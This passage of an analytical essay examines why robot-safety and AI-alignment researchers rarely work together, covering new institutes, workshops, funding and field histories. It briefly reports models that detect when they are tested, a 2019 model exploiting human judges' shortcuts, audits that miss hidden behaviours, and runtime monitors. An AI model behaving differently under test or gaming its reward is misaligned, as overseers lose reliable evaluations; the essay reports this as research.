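The institute also wants to run two workshops a year alongside robotics conferences. At some, participants would try to agree on research priorities, while others would be competitions, with problems announced 8 to 12 weeks in advance. In one proposed contest, teams would receive recordings of a robot at work, some of them unlike its training data, and build a monitor that flags the unfamiliar ones quickly and accurately. The maze monitor's builder could enter. If the entry reached the final, the institute would test it on real robots, which would solve the builder's biggest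 problem with robotics reviewers without the builder having to buy a robot.

A free online course is due in 2027, after the institute has learned from its first fellows and workshops.

As evidence that newcomers can make progress quickly, the institute cites methods that have already moved into the field. One is the reachability calculation from control theory. Engineers used to define a system's possible states by hand, as positions and speeds. Researchers have begun to run the calculation on a learned model's compressed description of the world, so that "unsafe" can cover more than a collision. Bajcsy's poster at the Philadelphia meeting, "Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance", was on the same theme.

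Most of the institute's programme is still a plan. It has published its case, called for papers and opened a form for people interested in the fellowship, but there is no public sign yet of a first group of fellows. It has contacts in both communities, since Gleave of FAR.AI and the control theorist Claire Tomlin both commented on its case before publication.

### Convergent Robotics

Benjamin Alt, the Bremen workshop's main contact, went on to help found a second new organisation, Convergent Robotics. He announced it on the EA Forum with Burns-Mill and Nelson. The laboratory will look for dangerous behaviour in advanced robots by trying to provoke it. The three describe the workshop as their first step towards understanding the problem, and want to work with the Physical AI Safety Institute.

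They agree with the institute's overall case but are less confident that the market will deal with ordinary accidents. They point out that employers have introduced technologies that severely harmed many workers before regulators responded.

Convergent Robotics intends to use real robots from the start because of a finding from alignment research that language models can sometimes detect when they are being tested. Alt and colleagues expect advanced robot models to detect simulations too, so good behaviour in simulation might not carry over to a real kitchen. If they are right, robot safety research cannot rely on cheap simulation, and alignment researchers without hardware will find it harder to take part.

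They also explain why methods for self-driving cars won't be enough. A household robot has to touch things to do its job, which a safe car avoids. A filter like the drone's would stop the robot from picking up a cup.

### Who wrote and paid for the *Science Robotics* article?

*Beyond alignment*, published on 29 April 2026, is the clearest product of both communities so far. Robey wrote it with eight colleagues. Pappas, Vijay Kumar, Hamed Hassani and the doctoral student Zachary Ravichandran are at Penn. Zico Kolter supervised Robey's postdoctoral work at Carnegie Mellon. Fazl Barez is at Oxford, and Eliot Krzysztof Jones and Jared Perlo are independent researchers.

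The article's recommendations combine the two traditions. It recommends written rules for the AI model, sometimes called a constitution, an idea from chatbot alignment. It also recommends safety checks at several stages of the robot's software, much as roboticists already put a filter after the controller, and training models on data that shows when an action is safe and when it isn't. Because the article only argues for what researchers should build, it shows that its authors can agree on an agenda but doesn't yet show that the combination works.

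The funding was mixed too. Penn Engineering credits DARPA, a military research alliance, two NSF-backed institutes, an NSF graduate fellowship and Coefficient Giving. It does not mention the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which was created to join the two kinds of funding, even though Pappas had one of its first awards. The programme apparently did not fund the best-known paper to combine both kinds.

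Several of the people behind the article also appear at the other events, as do Bajcsy and Tomlin.

| | Philadelphia meeting, 2025 | Bremen workshop, 2026 | Physical AI Safety Institute, 2026 | *Science Robotics*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrea Bajcsy | Poster | Speaker | Invited speaker | – |
| Claire Tomlin | Talk | – | Commented on its case | – |
| George Pappas | Participant | Speaker | – | Senior author |
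| Alexander Robey | Poster | Organiser | – | First author |
| Hamed Hassani | Participant | – | – | Co-author |

Most of these connections predate the events, since Bajcsy was Tomlin's student and Robey was Pappas's. The meetings gave existing collaborators a larger audience, but there is little evidence so far that they have led to new co-authorships between the two communities. The 2026 workshops are too recent to judge on this, since people who first met in Bremen in August have had less than four months to write together.

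## Do incentives cause the split, or do the two communities study different problems?

Most of the people behind the recent joint work already knew each other, and few others work in both fields. The incentive explanation is that many researchers would like to, but would lose papers, grants or jobs if they did. Another possibility is that designing a safety filter for a drone and searching an AI system for hidden goals are different problems, and that venues and funders have followed the people who study each one. A third is that people choose a field according to what they expect from AI. Someone who expects machines far more capable than people within ten years is unlikely to spend five years on drones.

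All three could be partly true, but they predict different things.

| | Incentives | Different problems | Different beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| New money for joint work | Attracts people from both sides | Attracts people whose topics already overlap | Attracts people who already share the same worry |
| The subjects begin to overlap | Little changes until the rewards do | Joint work follows within a few years | Little changes until both groups expect a similar future |
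| People who change fields | Mostly have secure jobs or contacts on both sides | Follow a problem from one field into the other | Have changed their minds about AI |

### How control and robotics drifted apart and came back

Control and robotics are a useful comparison because researchers in the two had similar incentives. Both fields were based largely in engineering departments and relied on government grants. Nasir names nine universities, including MIT, Berkeley and ETH Zürich, that account for a large share of the leading scholars in both.

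In the 1980s, roboticists and control theorists shared a favourite problem, the robot arm. Engineers could write down its equations of motion, which were complicated enough to be a serious test of new control theory. From the mid-1990s, roboticists turned to questions such as how a moving robot can work out where it is from noisy sensors. Control theorists turned to controllers that tolerate modelling errors, systems that combine software with physics, and networks. Nasir attributes the drift apart to these changes of topic and does not mention grants or jobs.

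The dates also suggest that separate venues didn't start the drift between the fields. Robotics had its own journal by 1982, its main conference by 1984 and a second large conference, IROS, by 1988, all while the fields were still close. Their return to each other also began with shared problems. Control barrier functions were applied to walking robots in 2015, and the journals that serve both fields appeared between 2016 and 2018. Nasir thinks the fields are now coming together because both need to certify machines that learn and work around people.

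This history supports the different-problems explanation, with some reservations. Nasir organises the history around leading scholars and what they worked on, which makes changes of topic easier to see than changes in funding. Funders may also have strengthened the drift after it began. DARPA's robot-car races rewarded the new methods for locating a vehicle, although the first race was in 2004, about a decade after the drift started. Because incentives in the two fields were similar, the case shows that fields can separate without a large difference in rewards, but not that the much larger differences between robotics and alignment are harmless.

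Personal ties also lasted after the fields drifted apart. Claire Tomlin, George Pappas and Aaron Ames all trained under the same Berkeley professor, Shankar Sastry, and all three work on the problems the fields now share.

### Alignment researchers used to write about robots

Alignment research was once closer to robotics than it is now. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues reviewed the earlier literature for DeepMind in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) and found that most of it assumed a system acting on a person's behalf, often physically. A well-known 2016 paper used a cleaning robot as an example and treated speech systems as relatively harmless. A 2017 set of safety tests used an agent that moved around a grid. Other researchers took their examples from video games.

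The move to language had begun by 2019, when Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues published *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train AI systems on goals that people can recognise but cannot write as a formula. Researchers had recently tried this with modern neural networks, but mostly in simple simulated environments. The team, all at OpenAI, switched to text because people usually express complicated values in words.

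They began with GPT-2, an early language model. People read four possible continuations of a passage and picked the best one. A second model learned to predict their choices and gave each text a score, r. GPT-2 then practised writing text that scored well, with a penalty for straying too far from its original style:

R = r − β · log(π/ρ)

R is the reward used in training. π is the probability that the model being trained gives to the text, ρ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β sets the size of the penalty. After 5,000 human comparisons, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's at least 86% of the time.

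The results were less reassuring when the model summarised articles. It typically copied whole sentences, and human judges rated these summaries highly. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that the model was exploiting simple rules of thumb the judges relied on. They had found a possible alignment failure without building a robot or a simulator.

In some experiments, "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" used a proportional controller, one of the simplest tools in control engineering, to adjust β, the weight of the penalty for straying from the original model. If the model had strayed 10% further than the target, for example, the controller raised β by 1%. Alignment researchers could evidently use basic control theory without a joint grant or workshop.

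### Did the subject or the incentives change first?

The reasons researchers gave at the time were mostly about the technology and its future. Kenton and colleagues argued that language models were improving so quickly that dangerous capabilities might arrive sooner than expected. They also thought a system limited to text would be easier to contain than a robot and might be able to explain itself in words. Companies can usually release digital products faster than physical ones, which made the problem more urgent. None of these reasons concerns publications, grants or jobs, though researchers seldom discuss career motives in a paper.

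OpenAI also closed its robotics team, which had taught a robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. Wojciech Zaremba, who led the team, said in the 2021 Weights & Biases podcast interview *What could make AI conscious?* that the main obstacle was a lack of data. Language models could learn a great deal from existing text before training for a particular task, but robots had no equivalent. Zaremba still believed in the team's approach and thought a robotics company would have continued. OpenAI stopped because its goal was general AI, and robotics no longer looked like the best way to reach it.

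This decision was about making AI more capable, but it also affected safety research because it removed a group of roboticists from a company where alignment researchers worked. It also shows that convenience matters, which none of the three explanations quite covers. Text was plentiful and robot data was scarce, regardless of what journals or funders wanted.

Anthropic's co-founders, several of whom had worked on these models at OpenAI, later described the change as part of their safety work. In a recorded conversation published by Anthropic, one of them said the "whole reason" for building larger language models was that the existing ones were not smart enough to learn properly from human feedback. Anthropic sells language models, so its founders have an interest in this account. But the 2019 paper, published before the company existed, had already called learning from feedback on language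 a key to making such training safe and practical.

Beliefs mattered too, but they don't explain the timing well. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2019 paper, defends the work done on human feedback between 2017 and 2020 by citing views about alignment held since 2015. Those views stayed much the same while the experiments moved from simulations to text. The main change was that language models had become good enough to study.

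Beliefs about language models then helped create new employers. Anthropic began in early 2021 with seven people who had left OpenAI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), Daniela Amodei called the company a "focused research bet", and Dario Amodei described that bet as combining safety research with ever larger models. One reason he gave for why large models seemed worth studying was that particular skills can appear suddenly as a model grows, even though its average error in predicting text falls smoothly. A model with five billion parameters always failed to add two three-digit numbers, while one with a hundred billion succeeded 70 or 80% of the time. The founders worried that more powerful AI might change just as abruptly, and they could study a mild version of this in the models they had.

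The incentives that now favour language models mostly came later. MATS started in late 2021, and Open Philanthropy's language-model rule comes from its 2025 call, so the researchers who led the move seem to have changed subject before the outside rewards changed. However, OpenAI was already paying Ziegler and colleagues and had its own language model for them to use. A student elsewhere might have followed them because the work was interesting, because it was cheap or because OpenAI was hiring, and a reader could not tell which from the student's paper.

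### What the joint programmes and careers add

NSF's programme on learned systems offered money to both communities, but few people from alignment organisations came to its grantees' meeting. Their low attendance fits a simple incentive explanation less well than it fits the view that the two communities study different problems or hold different beliefs. This evidence isn't decisive, because the eligibility rules favoured professors. Control researchers did respond to the money by working on learned systems, so funding can change what people study, at least when the new topic is close to the old one.

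The career histories give some support to each explanation. Anca Dragan doubted that general AI would arrive soon, but moved towards alignment because her robots already had to infer what people wanted. We would expect this if shared problems matter more than shared beliefs. The roboticist who told Irpan that specialisation is rewarded stayed in robotics because of incentives, which did not stop Irpan from leaving. Andrea Bajcsy had the advantage of a supervisor in each community, which would matter much less if the communities differed only in subject.

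### How control researchers describe AI research

Some control researchers think AI developers lack a proper engineering method. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, describe AI design as "largely an empirical, ad hoc craft". They argue that training cannot certify how a model will behave, because nobody can list every user, task and setting in advance. They want a controller that measures what the model is doing while it runs and corrects it. The controller could act inside the network, while the model is writing, or between its exchanges with people.

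They point out that engineers could control a jet engine without a complete mathematical account of it, by measuring a few important quantities and responding to them. An alignment researcher would probably ask which quantities to measure in a language model. A temperature sensor can show that an engine is overheating, but *AuditBench* showed how often an investigator fails to find an unwanted behaviour that a model does have.

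Other control researchers are more cautious about transferring their methods. Ullrich and colleagues note that control engineers usually start from an explicit mathematical description of a system, which makes it hard to apply their safety analysis directly to AI in general. This is some of the best evidence for the different-problems explanation, because Ullrich and colleagues want the transfer to succeed.

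In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) argue that the two fields have common goals and complementary strengths. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot says to take a bowl, nothing bad happens immediately, but the child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave. A safety filter could change the answer to "take a microwave-safe bowl", much as a drone's safety filter changes the thrust before a crash becomes unavoidable.

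In their view, control researchers can prove that a sequence of actions will stay safe but use crude models of human behaviour, while AI researchers have much richer models of people but no mature way to analyse where a long interaction will lead. They also distinguish between values, which a system should promote as far as possible, and needs, which it must never violate. Alignment researchers have mostly worked on values, while control researchers are used to treating safety as a strict limit.

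The bowl example is a good argument that the mathematics can carry over. But the drone's engineers could write down the distance to a tree, while the chatbot's developers would have to recognise an enormous range of household dangers and predict what a child will do next. The two communities may therefore share an abstract problem but need different things to make progress on it.

### Is preventing robot collisions a solved problem?

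Writers who approach robots from the alignment side often describe existing robot safety research as narrow. The Physical AI Safety Institute says this research deals almost entirely with systems that have specific tasks and clear definitions of safety. It also criticises alignment researchers for what it sees as an unwitting bet that future frontier AI will resemble today's language models. One LessWrong post goes further and calls stopping a robot from bumping into people a solved problem. According to the post, current efforts guard against collisions but leave the model's decisions unguarded.

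Many robotics researchers would reject the word "solved". Bajcsy and Fisac call it a "central open challenge" to guarantee a machine's behaviour across different people and settings. Engineers can get a guarantee by assuming that people might do almost anything, but the machine then becomes too cautious even in ordinary situations. Liu and colleagues' drone sometimes got stuck even though its obstacles weren't people.

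Factories offer another reason for doubt. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson note that current standards aim to prevent forceful collisions, yet most robots that have to touch things still need fences or similar protection. Fences keep people safe in a factory, but a robot helping someone out of bed can't be fenced off from that person.

The LessWrong claim is more reasonable if restricted to machines with good sensors, known surroundings and strict limits on force, for which engineers have reliable methods. But household robots have to recognise a person before they can avoid one, and they increasingly do so with learned models that can make mistakes. The post includes the caveat that safety filters act on what a robot perceives, which may be wrong.

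Robotics researchers can also be dismissive of newcomers. *Embodied AI* (2025) calls its own title partly a marketing term for an evolution of traditional robotics, and notes that researchers have studied robot safety for decades. But much of that research was on machines that could not take an instruction such as "tidy the kitchen".

These descriptions could themselves help keep the communities apart. An alignment researcher who thinks collision avoidance is a solved problem has little reason to read control papers, even if a grant would pay for the time, and a roboticist has little reason to attend the institute's workshop if they think "physical AI safety" is a new name for old work. Better information might help both, even if incentives stayed the same.

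### How a difference of subject can become a barrier

A difference in research problems can also create incentives that then keep the two communities apart. Suppose a few researchers choose language models because they are easy to study and seem likely to become dangerous. They start companies and hire people with the same skills. Their former colleagues become mentors and grant evaluators, and prefer work they can judge. A few years later, a control theory student who is equally worried about AI has to compete with applicants who have more relevant experience.

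Alignment researchers moved to working on text in 2019, before MATS's scoring formula or Open Philanthropy's rule existed. They may have moved because of the problems they wanted to study, but incentives now seem to reinforce the split. A control student who applies to MATS today can lose points for having a different background.

This process doesn't always separate fields permanently. Control and robotics kept their own conferences but still came back together when they shared a problem. But a roboticist who returned to control theory could usually stay in the same department and apply to familiar government agencies. Moving into alignment more often means finding a new kind of employer.

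Robot foundation models now provide a test of whether differences of subject keep the two communities apart. According to the Physical AI Safety Institute, attempts to control robots with language models gave poor results until late 2023. If subject was the main barrier, joint work should have become more common since then. The recent workshops and the *Science Robotics* article suggest that it has, but they involve many of the same people, and three years is a short time to change fields. If robots and chatbots run on very similar models by 2030 and the two communities still rarely work together, differences of subject will be a much weaker explanation.

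### What data would separate the explanations?

Funders and fellowships could provide the best evidence by following up the applicants they narrowly accepted and narrowly rejected, who should be similar on average. If the control engineers who just won alignment funding are still working on alignment three years later, while those who just missed it have returned to drones, that would be strong evidence that money matters. If both groups have stayed in alignment, the grants made little difference. If both have returned to drones, the grant was not enough to keep them, perhaps because the work did not suit them or because they saw no permanent job in it.

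The Alignment Project attracted more than 800 applications, but it may be too small for this test. If 5% came from control engineers, that would be about 40 applications, with perhaps four close to the cut-off. The fund also let each backer use its own criteria, so there may be no single cut-off to study. MATS is more promising because it ranks its empirical applicants with one formula and runs several cohorts that researchers could combine. MATS could also check how many control engineers would have advanced without the reduction for distant experience.

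Neither study would include people who never applied because they expected to fail. Finding them would require a survey of doctoral students in both fields. Asking new students when they expect AI to surpass people, and how dangerous they think it will be, would help test the belief explanation. If students in the two fields already disagree in their first month, their beliefs probably influenced which field they chose. If they start with similar views and diverge later, they more likely picked up their views from colleagues.

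Publication records could help show whether the two communities study different problems. Roytburg and Miller found that removing a few well-connected authors from their network made AI safety and AI ethics much more segregated. The same test on robotics and alignment could show how much the links between them depend on people such as Pappas and Tomlin. An even more useful test would match papers on nearly identical topics, such as monitors for learned systems, and compare citations between the communities with citations within each one. If researchers cite close matches from the other community as often as those from their own, most of the gap probably comes from differences in subject. If they cite them much less often, something else is keeping the communities apart, though it could be ignorance of the other literature as easily as fear of losing jobs or grants.
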